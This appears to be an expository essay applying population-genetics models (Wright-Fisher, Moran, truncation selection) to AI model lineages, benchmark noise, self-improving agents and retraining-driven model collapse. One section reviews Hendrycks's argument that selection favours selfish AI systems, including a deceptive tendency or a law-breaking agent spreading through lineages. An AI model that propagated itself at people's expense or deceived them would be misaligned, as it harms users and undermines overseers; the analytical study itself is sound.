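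When whole models carry the variant, the formulas use the population size, the length of a generation, the number of starting copies and the offspring variance. The table gives rough values for three cases. The values for the public repository come mostly from records of which models descend from which, and the others are illustrative assumptions.

| | Running copies of one model | Models on a public repository | Competing product lines |
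|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | an installed copy | a published model | a developer's current model |
| Successor | the copy that replaces it | a model fine-tuned from it | a later release that builds on it |
| N | thousands to millions | about 190,000 fine-tunes | about ten |
| Generation | days to months | about a month in the longest lines | several months |
| Starting copies | often a thousand or more | one | one |
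| Offspring variance | about 1 if fates are independent | about 1,250 | 1 or less |

### Running copies of one model

Computers copy weights exactly, so running copies of a model fit the assumption of exact inheritance better than any organism does. Exact copying also produces no variants, so selection cannot act until someone installs one, often on many machines at once.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 machines receive a variant with a 3 per cent advantage. If the owner of each machine decides separately what to run next, each line has a 0.942 chance of dying out, and the chance that all 1,000 do is 0.942 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 10^26.

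The population size N is the number of separate decisions about which model to keep, so 1,000 copies that one decision can withdraw count as a single copy. Suppose that 100 companies run 1,000 machines each, and that each company always runs one model on all its machines. Then N is 100, and a variant that starts at one company has a 5.8 per cent chance of taking over. If 1,000 companies run 100 machines each, N is 1,000 and the variant's 1,000 copies belong to ten companies, so they count as ten copies and the chance is 45 per cent.

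Copies may also be only partly independent of one another. Suppose owners decide separately, but the developer has a 1 per cent chance in every generation of recalling the variant everywhere. Starting from 1,000 copies among 100,000, a variant with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 460 generations to reach fixation. The chance of no recall in that time is 1 per cent, or 63 per cent if the recall risk is 0.1 per cent per generation. Installing the variant on more machines shortens the time to fixation but doesn't change the risk in each generation.

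### Models on a public repository

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. It held 1.86 million models when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped their family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, and Gilestro puts the number at more than three million by 2026. Many entries name the model they derive from, so researchers can trace descent. One IBM language model had 146 descendants. Of these, 18 were direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed versions, and only two of the 18 had children of their own.

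Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. Two fine-tunes picked at random therefore share a parent 0.66 per cent of the time, the same rate as if 152 equally popular parents had produced them all. In a Wright-Fisher population of 191,072, two random members would share a parent with probability 1 in 191,072. To match the observed rate, a population of that size would need a variance in offspring number of about 1,250 instead of 1.

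With that variance and s = 0.03, the estimated chance of fixation, 2s/σ², drops from 6 per cent to about 0.005 per cent, or one in 21,000, which is still nine times the chance for a neutral variant. An advantage of 0.3 per cent would make fixation only about 1.5 times as likely as for a neutral variant, compared with more than a thousand times as likely in a Wright-Fisher population of the same size.

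This calculation assumes that models differ in popularity by chance. If popular models are better, part of the variance is due to selection. But selection would require children to inherit their parents' popularity, and they don't appear to. A fine-tune has 0.21 fine-tunes of its own on average. Choosing a random pair of siblings and taking one of them favours large families, and the average for fine-tunes chosen this way is only 0.08. The children of the most popular models are therefore less popular than other fine-tunes, though some may be too new to have been adapted yet.

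A few parents account for most of the variance. Ten parents with about 4,800 fine-tunes each would produce roughly the recorded number of sibling pairs and the recorded 193 billion sibling triples. Together, those ten would have a quarter of all fine-tunes. Whether a new variant spreads then depends mainly on whether the model carrying it becomes one of these few parents, so the formula's assumption that a lineage grows gradually from one copy no longer fits.

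When reproduction is even more concentrated, 2s/σ² gives impossible answers. Boenkost and colleagues construct an example in which one randomly chosen member of each generation produces an outsized share of the offspring, and the formula gives a beneficial variant a lower chance of fixation than a neutral one. This happens whenever the effective number of parents falls below 1/(2s), which is about 17 for a 3 per cent advantage. The effective number for all fine-tunes on Hugging Face is 152.

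Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, appear to be below that limit. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports that one parent accounts for 28.2 per cent of the fine-tuning links between such models, and three parents for 48.9 per cent. These shares imply an effective number of about eight parents. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the top fifteen parents' shares add up to 100 per cent and so seem to exclude smaller parents. With eight parents and a 3 per cent advantage, 2s/σ² is only half the neutral chance. Kimura's formula, with both exponents divided by σ², gives a more sensible result, about a quarter above the neutral chance.

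The recorded lineages are also short. Only 21 per cent of fine-tunes have a parent that is itself a fine-tune, and only 6 per cent go back one step further. Laufer and colleagues found some models nearly 40 generations deep, counting every kind of derivation. A variant with a 3 per cent advantage needs nearly 190 generations to take over, even allowing for the faster growth of surviving lineages when reproduction is this unequal. That would take more than 15 years at about one generation a month, the pace of the longest lineages.

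A population whose members leave an average of 0.21 successors cannot replace itself through descent alone. That figure is an underestimate, because many developers do not record a parent and recent models have had little time to leave successors, but much of the renewal still comes from newly trained base models. About 60 per cent of the vision-language models in Cebrian's data have no recorded parent, and only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models were vision-language models. The ability to handle images spread mainly through new base models and their descendants. A variant that exists only in the weights of an older family disappears when developers abandon that family, unless they carry the variant over through data or a training recipe.

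### Competing product lines

Suppose ten developers compete, each with one main line of models. A developer that bases its next release on a rival's recipe gives the rival's lineage an extra successor and ends its own. If each of the ten picks a recipe afresh in every round, the population follows the Wright-Fisher model. A variant that starts in one lineage with a 3 per cent advantage has the same 13 per cent chance of taking over as in any such population of ten, hardly better than a neutral variant's 10 per cent. It would need an advantage of roughly 35 to 40 per cent to have an even chance.

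Developers usually build on their own previous AI model, so the Moran model, which replaces one member of the population at a time, is more realistic. If one developer at a time adopts a recipe, and the variant is 3 per cent more likely than a rival to be adopted, its chance of taking over is 11.4 per cent. A neutral variant that takes over needs about 90 such adoptions on average. Under either mathematical model, all ten products can end up sharing a behavioural tendency that gave them no advantage.

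Counting users instead of developers reverses the result. If ten million users choose independently each month, a product that starts with a tenth of them and has a 3 per cent advantage will almost certainly win the market, reaching half the users after about 73 months. But its developer can withdraw or replace it for all its users at once. The large N applies to competition for market share, but not to which recipe the next models inherit, where N is the small number of developers.

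### Whether AI lineages undergo natural selection

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection is likely to shape AI systems whatever methods engineers use to build them. The argument rests on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: members of the population must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must propagate at different rates. Hendrycks expects that there will be many AI agents with different goals and abilities, and that developers will copy or imitate some more than others.

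In this account, versions can resemble each other without reproduction, because a new model can learn from an older one, imitate it or reuse its architecture and data. Hendrycks adds that the number of generations matters, not years, and that AI systems could go through several in minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument but draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it is not independent support.

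Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems whose behaviour increases their own propagation, often at the expense of others. Part of this conclusion follows from the definition, but the claim that the traits that help AI systems spread will harm people needs evidence. Hendrycks gives the example of an agent told not to get caught breaking the law, which has more options than one told never to break it. However, Hendrycks also lists usefulness to the user among the traits likely to spread.

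*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) disputes the claim that competition for limited resources always produces selection. Corporations compete and sometimes spin off new ones, but a spin-off may not closely resemble its parent, because much of a company's character comes from its executives, who can't be copied. If resemblance fades after four generations, selection cannot accumulate for longer than that. DNA copying is accurate enough to preserve a variant for the hundreds of generations it needs to spread. Yudkowsky attributes the complex features of companies mainly to human design and thinks bankruptcy adds only a little selection.

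Both writers rely on the Price equation, in which the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus a correction for any differences between successors and their parents. Hendrycks is right that the equation does not require exact copying, but the correction can outweigh selection. Suppose 10 per cent of models carry a variant with a 3 per cent advantage. Selection alone raises their share to 10.3 per cent in one generation. If 15 per cent of the carriers' successors lose the variant, the share falls to 8.7 per cent.

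If each successor loses the variant with probability u, a carrier with fitness advantage s has an average of (1 + s)(1 − u) successors that still carry it. The lineage can last only if this average exceeds 1. A 3 per cent advantage is therefore not enough if u is above 2.9 per cent.

Laufer and colleagues found that, between parent and child models on Hugging Face, the licence changes in 15 per cent of cases and the task label in 23 per cent. Traits lost at those rates would need fitness advantages of about 18 and 30 per cent to persist by descent. However, developers choose these labels and can change them while keeping most of a model's behaviour, so nobody can infer from these rates how faithfully fine-tuning preserves a trait such as a tendency to deceive.

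One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that his conditions concern the evolution of complex adaptations, whereas a single step of selection can matter by itself. If one self-replicating device loses the circuit that stops it from copying itself, its descendants can take over without evolving anything new. This objection applies to rare AI variants, which only need to spread. Another commenter observed that companies copy successful ideas without any reproduction, and a third replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control even after decades of promotion. A fourth was more worried about software than about devices, because software copies itself quickly and accurately.

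Many generations of selection require new copies to keep replacing old ones, so making a million copies quickly does not by itself provide a million generations. Yudkowsky's list of conditions includes the frequent birth of a significant fraction of the population, because once copies have used up all the available resources, new ones can appear only as old ones disappear.

The fewer generations a variant has in which to spread, the larger the advantage it needs. To rise from 1 per cent of a population to half of it, a variant needs an advantage of 12 per cent if it has 40 generations and about 360 per cent if it has three. Hendrycks's argument is therefore most plausible for traits that make developers or customers abandon the alternatives quickly. For an advantage of 3 per cent, Yudkowsky's objection is stronger unless inheritance is much more faithful, and the rounds much more numerous,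 than the repository data suggest.

### When model lineages follow the Wright-Fisher model

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, states exact conditions under which the biological model carries over. The paper treats a whole trained model as the organism and a single training run as its development. The trait under selection is the model's encoding, meaning which states of the world the model distinguishes in its predictions. Over a period in which the tasks stay roughly the same, a population of model lineages follows Wright-Fisher dynamics with mutation if:

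1. each model's encoding stays fixed while it is in use;
2. its fitness depends only on how well it performs, and not on how common its type is;
3. the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness;
4. successors inherit the parent's encoding, apart from changes that occur with fixed probabilities;
5. the next generation depends only on the present one, and not on earlier history.

The proof is short because these conditions already describe a Wright-Fisher population. The conditions are useful mainly as a checklist. For example, the third and fourth together imply that the children of popular models are also popular, which the Hugging Face counts do not show.

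Dalla Riva considers some departures from the paper's assumptions harmless. Engineers who aim their changes at better performance, or borrow methods from other laboratories, may speed up the search without changing its target. More serious departures are advantages that depend strongly on the mix of competitors, tasks that change quickly, and interventions that change what developers are selecting for. Dalla Riva calls the assumptions "more plausible in controlled microgpt populations than in commercial LLM markets". Microgpt is a very small language model that a single researcher can train many times.

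Dalla Riva used such models in an experiment on computer code, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The inherited trait was a training recipe, which set the share of bracket-containing code in the training data. At a share of zero, the models learned from the same code without its brackets. Dalla Riva scored each model by how much better it predicted correct code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The score was about zero at a share of zero, 0.46 at 10 per cent and 0.78 at 100 per cent.

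A Wright-Fisher procedure then chose parents according to their scores. Over 25 generations the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89, with some noise. The experiment shows that selection among trained models can change an inherited recipe, even though no model was directly trained to tell correct brackets from shuffled ones. It does not test whether real developers behave like a Wright-Fisher population, since the program imposed that rule. It also does not measure early loss, because recipes with plenty of brackets were already common at the start.

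## Selection by noisy evaluation

In Dalla Riva's experiment, a program chose the parents of each new generation by their scores. Many developers similarly test candidate models and build on the ones that score best. A fixed selection rule converts benchmark scores into fitness, so we can calculate how large a fitness advantage a given score gain provides.

Chance affects such a process in two ways. First, the number of successors a model leaves is partly random, so a lone copy is easily lost even when scores are perfectly accurate. Second, the scores contain errors, so a worse model can get the successors a better one should have had. Under the most common selection rule, these errors also reduce the variant's average advantage.

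### From a score gain to a fitness advantage

That rule is truncation selection, in which only candidates above a cut-off reproduce. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* defines it so that all survivors have the same expected number of offspring, however far above the cut-off they scored.

Suppose that a developer keeps a share f of the candidates, and that scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This spread includes both real differences and measurement error. An ordinary candidate passes if it scores z standard deviations above the mean, where z depends on f. A variant that adds a points passes if the rest of its score is only z − a/σ standard deviations above the mean. If a is small, this raises its chance of passing from f to about f + h × a/σ, where h is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Dividing by f gives the fitness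 advantage:

s ≈ i × a/σ, where i = h/f.

The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the average survivor outscores the average candidate. It is 0.80 when half the candidates survive and 1.75 when a tenth do. Geneticists use the same approach for farm and laboratory animals. For example, *Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection* combines i with the measured effects of genes to estimate how strongly breeding for high or low body weight favoured each gene.

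Suppose there are 1,000 candidates whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer keeps the top tenth, copies each survivor ten times and gives every copy a new score. An ordinary candidate passes 10 per cent of the time, and one with a variant that adds 1 point passes 17.2 per cent of the time. Since each survivor is copied ten times, a carrier leaves 1.72 successors on average, so s is 0.72. The approximation gives 0.58, which is too low because it assumes a very small gain, and 1 point is a third of a standard deviation.

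In a Wright-Fisher population, an advantage of 72 per cent would give a single copy a 70 per cent chance of survival. Here its chance P satisfies

P = 0.172 × (1 − (1 − P)^10),

which gives only 12.8 per cent. Nearly all the danger is in the first round, which the carrier fails 83 per cent of the time. If it passes, at least one of its ten copies founds a lasting line about three times out of four.

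| Share kept | Copies of each survivor | Carrier passes | Advantage s | Single copy establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.3% | 1.31 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 17% | 0.72 | 13% |
| 20% | 5 | 31% | 0.53 | 21% |
| 50% | 2 | 63% | 0.26 | 41% |

Stricter selection gives the variant a larger advantage but a smaller chance of establishing. Animal breeders face the same conflict, and Robertson (1960) worked out the best compromise in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*. For a gene at a given starting frequency, the chance of fixation depends only on N times s, where N is the effective number of parents and s is the gene's selective advantage. If the number of candidates is fixed, N is proportional to f, the fraction kept, and s is proportional to h/f, where h is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. Their product is therefore proportional to h, which is greatest when the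 cutoff is in the middle of the curve. Keeping half the animals thus gives the greatest eventual improvement, although keeping fewer gives faster progress at first.

Averaging repeated evaluations helps by reducing σ. If the whole 3-point spread is measurement error, averaging four runs halves it, and the variant's chance of establishing doubles to about 26 per cent when the developer keeps a tenth of the candidates. If real differences between candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging cannot reduce the spread below 2 points, so the chance never exceeds 19 per cent.

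Averaging also requires more evaluations per candidate. Scoring 250 candidates four times takes as many evaluations as scoring 1,000 candidates once. The larger population produces four times as many new variants, each half as likely to establish, so about twice as many establish. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) supports noisy scoring that uses less evaluation per candidate. In its experiments, scoring candidates on a random part of the test set kept their quality close to that achieved with full scoring, while quality stayed fairly low without any scores.

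Guaranteeing the top-scoring model a place barely helps a variant with a small gain in a large population. Among 1,000 candidates, a carrier with a 1-point gain has the top score only 0.3 per cent of the time. The guarantee matters far more when a developer keeps a single current model and replaces it whenever a candidate scores higher, because the population then has one member and acceptance is fixation. If each model gets one fresh score with a 3-point error, a candidate that is 1 point better replaces the current model 59 per cent of the time, an equal one 50 per cent and one that is 1 point worse 41 per cent. In the population of 1,000, the worse variant would leave only 0.53 successors on average and die out. Keeping a single model therefore makes better variants more likely to take over, but it also lets in many worse ones.

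### How noisy benchmarks are

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the error in a benchmark score into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains one particular set of questions out of many that would have served equally well. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to

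√(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions, if both models answer the same questions once. With 500 questions and 50 per cent accuracy, this is 2.2 points. A 1-point gain is less than half of that. To detect it four times out of five at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer would need about 20,000 questions.

Prediction noise is usually the larger part, so averaging repeated runs helps considerably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

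Recent measurements of run-to-run variation range widely. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90 per cent of the results varied by less than 1 point, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on a benchmark of 100 questions. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured, because the model always chose its most probable answer. *VANTAGE-Bench* notes that such stable scores don't justify ranking two models, because repeated runs on the same questions cannot measure data noise.

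Training adds a third source of error. Two runs of the same recipe give different models if they use different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the resulting variation in scores was roughly twice the 3.4-point sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), seeds changed a text-similarity score by 0.6 to 1.0 points, about as much as the choice of test items did, so a 1-point difference between single runs was not meaningful. Repeating the training of a large model is often too expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in score among the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of a single run instead.

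Published rankings often don't account for these errors. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), one public leaderboard had too few questions to resolve 11 of 40 pairwise rankings, and another benchmark had too few to resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten. Adding error bars doesn't always solve the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

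A variant's fate depends partly on whether its lineage inherits the evaluation error. Prediction noise is new in each round, so it averages out over generations. Data noise persists while developers reuse the same questions. A lineage that happens to suit those questions keeps its advantage in every round, even if it is no better at anything else. Whether successors inherit seed variation depends on how developers make them. If developers copy the weights, successors keep the real improvement from a lucky training run. If developers retrain from the recipe, that improvement is lost, and the original score overstated the recipe's quality.

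Selection can also act on gains too small to measure in practice. If the top tenth survive and scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, a 3 per cent fitness advantage corresponds to a gain of about 0.04 points. Detecting that gain directly would take about 13 million questions. Repeated selection in a large population would still favour the variant, but a single copy would establish itself only about 0.7 per cent of the time because so few candidates survive each round.

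### Lucky scores

The candidate with the highest score is usually good, lucky or both, so its score tends to overstate its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected group's superiority its offspring will inherit:

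real superiority = h² × measured superiority.

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If real differences have a standard deviation of 1 point and errors have one of 3 points, h² is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The top scorer among four candidates then has an expected score 3.3 points above the group's average, but its expected real advantage is 0.33 points. With 16 candidates, the expected score is 5.6 points above average and the real advantage is 0.56 points. Testing more candidates therefore finds a better one on average, but its score also overstates its quality by more.

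Accepting only apparent improvements makes the exaggeration worse when most changes are harmful. A change that lowers true performance by one standard error still scores higher than the current model 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, its apparent improvement averages half a standard error. If candidates are all slightly harmful and the developer draws new test questions each round, performance declines steadily while every accepted change looks like an improvement. Hu and Tang compare this to the slightly harmful mutations that become fixed in small populations.

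These ideas were tested on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of selection questions. The instructions were also scored on 600 questions that were never used for selection. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instructions were only a single sentence. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites were real improvements. With 16 selection questions, the top-scoring rewrite's real lead over its generation's average was 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead.

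Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with a plan fixed in advance. At the end of the runs, the score on the selection set exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. More questions also produced better instructions on a question-sorting task, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 14 to 24 points. On school mathematics problems, the gains were small and did not clearly depend on the number of questions. Stricter rules for accepting a change, including significance tests, did not beat simple acceptance over whole runs.

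One possible reason is that a lucky score also makes a model harder to replace. Suppose the current model has the best score among ten equally good models, each scored once with a 3-point error. Its score is on average 4.6 points too high. A challenger that is truly 1 point better beats that score only about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if the developer rescored both models. Hu and Tang found signs of this effect but could not isolate it. The final gain did not improve in the one setting where they drew new questions every generation.

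The exaggeration also appears in GEPA, a widely used tool that improves instructions by having a language model reflect on its failures. When Hu and Tang started it from an already strong program and gave it 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In Hu and Tang's own loops, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gains. Individual estimates were still wrong by about 6 points, as large as a typical gain.

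Evolutionary searches show a similar pattern. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) evolved teams of small models to write code. Scores fell by 5 to 7 per cent when the researchers averaged five new runs. Each generation had only 25 test problems, so one lucky answer added 4 points. The search with the highest original score did not produce the design that did best on retesting.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares an evolutionary method with random search for designing rewards. During the search, the evolutionary method's best candidate scored 0.707 and random search's best scored 0.610. When three finalists from each method were re-evaluated with new seeds, all the evolutionary finalists' scores fell and all the random-search finalists' scores rose, and the random-search winner finished ahead by 0.632 to 0.596. The winner's curse explains why the evolutionary scores fell but not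 why the random-search scores rose, and the paper acknowledges that the new seeds may have suited the random-search candidates better.

### How working systems select

DeepMind's population-based training is an early example of selection among neural networks. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained 10 to 80 networks in parallel and compared their scores at intervals. In one version, a network in the bottom fifth copied the weights and training settings of a random network in the top fifth, then changed the settings slightly and continued training. In another, the worse of two networks copied the better one only if a statistical test found a significant difference between their last ten game scores.

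The bottom-fifth rule is much gentler than keeping the top tenth, because the middle three fifths carry on unchanged. The variant worth a third of a standard deviation has an s of only 0.19, but a lone carrier has a 12 per cent chance of being replaced in the first round, compared with 83 per cent under the top-tenth rule, and about an even chance of establishing. This assumes that the gain persists through further training. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while 20 to 40 networks were enough for consistent improvement. They also noticed that networks that got lucky while exploring a game spread quickly. That luck could be useful, since the copies inherited what the lucky network had learned.

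*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a more recent mathematical treatment, uses a different rule, in which a network's chance of being a parent is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. A score gain of *a* then multiplies a network's expected number of successors by e^*a*. In a large population, random score errors don't change this advantage, because they multiply every network's average weight by the same factor. Their only effect is to increase the variance in offspring number, which adds to drift.

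Newer systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs instead of network weights. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) describes how they keep an archive of high-scoring programs and ask a language model to alter or combine some of them. It also cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had compared its results with a random search on the same budget. Single runs are a poor guide to which search method is best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on five tasks and found that the ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty.

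In self-modifying agents, the program under selection also writes its successors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to edit software. Over 80 rounds, agents modified their own code, and every agent that could still edit code entered a permanent archive. The system preferred parents with high scores and few existing children, but it could choose any agent in the archive. A variant can't disappear from the archive, though its carriers may never be chosen as parents again.

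Because scores were noisy, Zhang and colleagues tested agents in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, every agent first attempted 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. Only agents that solved more than 40 per cent and ranked in the archive's top two attempted 200. The best agent solved 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second benchmark, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7 per cent on the full set, while the first agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Selecting agents with lucky scores would produce a drop for the winner alone, although with 50 tasks a gap of 7 points is only about one standard error.

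The best agent's line of descent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues regard them as stepping stones, but the agents were tested on so few tasks that either drop could have been measurement error.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two other self-modifying agents that choose parents differently. SICA promotes the best agent so far to write the next one, so it risks building on a lucky score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants, which also averages out some of the noise. Robertson found that using relatives' records in animal breeding speeds up early progress but always lowers the eventual limit, though perhaps only slightly in large populations. Scores have risen well above those of 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*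 (2026) cites a system that solved 78.3 per cent of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, with a standard error of about 5 points.

### Descent from a single ancestor

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two population-based training experiments. In each, every final network descended from a single initial network, although several large families survived for a long time before one replaced the rest. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine necessarily share an ancestor because its archive starts with one agent. *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026) traces the ancestry of the best results in two runs of an evolutionary search. The ancestry involved several branches in one run and mainly a single lineage in the other.

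If a whole population descends from one ancestor, that doesn't show that this ancestor was better than the others. Jaderberg and colleagues note that copying can only reduce the number of original networks with surviving descendants. The number of original lineages also falls in a Wright-Fisher population without selection.

One of the two family trees came from a population of 45 image-generating networks that had about 200 opportunities to copy one another. Even if their scores had been pure noise, the bottom-fifth rule would have left them all with a single common ancestor after about 150 rounds on average. Repeating the run from the same 45 starting networks would be more informative, because if chance alone decided the winner, the same ancestor would win the second run only one time in 45.

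## Retraining on model output

Developers can pass traits from one model to the next without copying weights, by training the new model on text or images that the older one produced. The variant is then a behaviour or piece of knowledge that appears at some frequency in the training data, and the population is the sample each new model learns from. Models that repeatedly train on their own output tend to lose rare outputs and become less varied, which researchers call model collapse. Part of that loss is ordinary drift. *Structural Drift* described sequential learning as drift before deep learning, using the game of Telephone as its example.

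### One round of retraining

Gilestro's inheritance model represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability. An item may be a fact, a capability or a way of behaving. Each generation has three steps:

1. The parent produces n examples, each an independent draw from its probabilities.
2. The operator may add m real examples from a source that never changes.
3. The child's probability for each item becomes that item's share of the n + m examples.

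If there are no real examples and the variant appears in k of the n draws, the child produces the variant with probability k/n. Each example in the next sample therefore has a k/n chance of carrying it, as if its type were copied from one of the n old examples chosen at random. This is the Wright-Fisher model, with examples as individuals. The match is exact because the third step assumes that the child reproduces the frequencies in its training data without error.

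Fixation only makes sense for items that are alternatives to one another, such as different ways of answering the same question. Two facts are not alternatives in this sense, because a model can know both. For a behaviour, n is best read as the number of training examples that involve a choice between that behaviour and its alternatives.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, independently proved the same equivalence for a simple language model that draws words according to their frequency. If nothing favours a word that fills k of the M places in a text, it eventually takes over the text with probability k/M. Replacing only part of the text each time slows the process but doesn't change that probability.

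Most rare items disappear long before any item takes over. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived an approximation, e^(−2k/t), for the chance that an item with k initial copies has vanished by generation t. For ten copies, this gives 37 per cent after 20 generations and 82 per cent after 100.

Riis also ran the loop on real prose, with a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 generations of full replacement, 47 per cent of Arthur Conan Doyle's vocabulary remained, 45 per cent of Jane Austen's and 41 per cent of Charles Darwin's. When the program replaced only half the text each time, more than 80 per cent remained for all three. This difference is much larger than Riis's formula predicts, since replacing half the text should slow drift by only a quarter. The program may have kept the same passages every time,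 while the theorem assumes they are chosen at random each time.

### Adding a filter

Gilestro's retraining model does not include selection. The following calculation adds it and is not from the paper. Suppose a filter keeps examples with the variant 3 per cent more often than others, each model learns from n = 10,000 examples, and the variant starts at 0.1 per cent, or ten copies. The next sample contains 10.3 copies on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Each copy has the usual 5.8 per cent chance of leaving descendants that persist, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.942^10, or about 45 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent without the filter.

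A variant that succeeds takes about 450 rounds of retraining to reach fixation, or nearly 40 years at one round a month.

Because the variant starts at a given frequency and not as a single copy, a larger sample contains more copies of it:

| Examples per generation | Starting copies | Chance of fixation with the filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 45% | 0.1% |
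| 100,000 | 100 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

When the training set is very large, only the rarest behaviours are therefore at much risk of being lost by chance early on. The filter's selection criteria and how faithfully the new model learns matter much more.

### Networks that do not copy exactly

Trained networks do not copy their training data exactly, and Gilestro found that they deviate from the drift model in opposite directions. Two kinds of network that generate sequences smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items absent from their training data. Lost items could therefore return, so the networks collapsed more slowly than the drift model predicts, but they also kept producing items that the real source did not contain.

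An image autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and redraw pictures, instead sharpened the distribution by favouring the most common kinds. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) and, within fifteen generations of training on its own drawings, produced only one. Drift alone would be far too slow to cause this. With 1,000 drawings per generation, the chance that two random examples are of different kinds would still be 98.5 per cent of its starting value after fifteen generations.

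Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable setting to the copying step. For smoothing, the setting acts like a mutation rate that shifts the child's distribution toward a fixed background distribution. Even a little smoothing prevents fixation. If smoothing replaces 1 per cent of the distribution each generation with items other than the variant, a variant with a 3 per cent advantage levels off at about two thirds of the sample.

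For sharpening, the setting is a temperature, which makes common outputs commoner and rare ones rarer. A small amount is enough to defeat a small advantage. Suppose that sharpening raises the variant's odds to the power 1.05 each generation. At a frequency of 0.1 per cent the odds are 0.001/0.999, or 0.001001, and

0.001001^1.05 = 0.001001 × 0.001001^0.05 = 0.001001 × 0.708.

Sharpening therefore cuts the variant's odds by 29 per cent, while the filter raises them by 3 per cent. Together they reduce the odds by 27 per cent per generation (0.708 × 1.03 = 0.729), and after five generations ten expected copies fall to fewer than two. The variant would need an advantage of 41 per cent to break even at this frequency. With an advantage of 3 per cent, it breaks even only at a frequency of about 36 per cent. Sharpening helps the variant only above 50 per cent.

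This calculation, which is again not from the paper, treats everything other than the variant as one common alternative. If the alternatives were instead 999 items, each as rare as the variant, raising every probability to the same power would leave the probabilities unchanged after rescaling them to sum to one. So a rare way of answering a question is most likely to disappear where one standard answer dominates.

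Other studies disagree about how much such biases matter. Benati and colleagues trained a small network on sequences that move among 30 states, then retrained it repeatedly on its own predictions. In 100 repeats, the network lost its first state after about 310 rounds on average, and the distribution of these times closely matched pure drift. But a hundred repeats would miss a modest bias, and losing the first state is only the start of a collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that one systematic error, truncation, is enough to move diffusion image generators steadily away from the real data, even without random sampling error.

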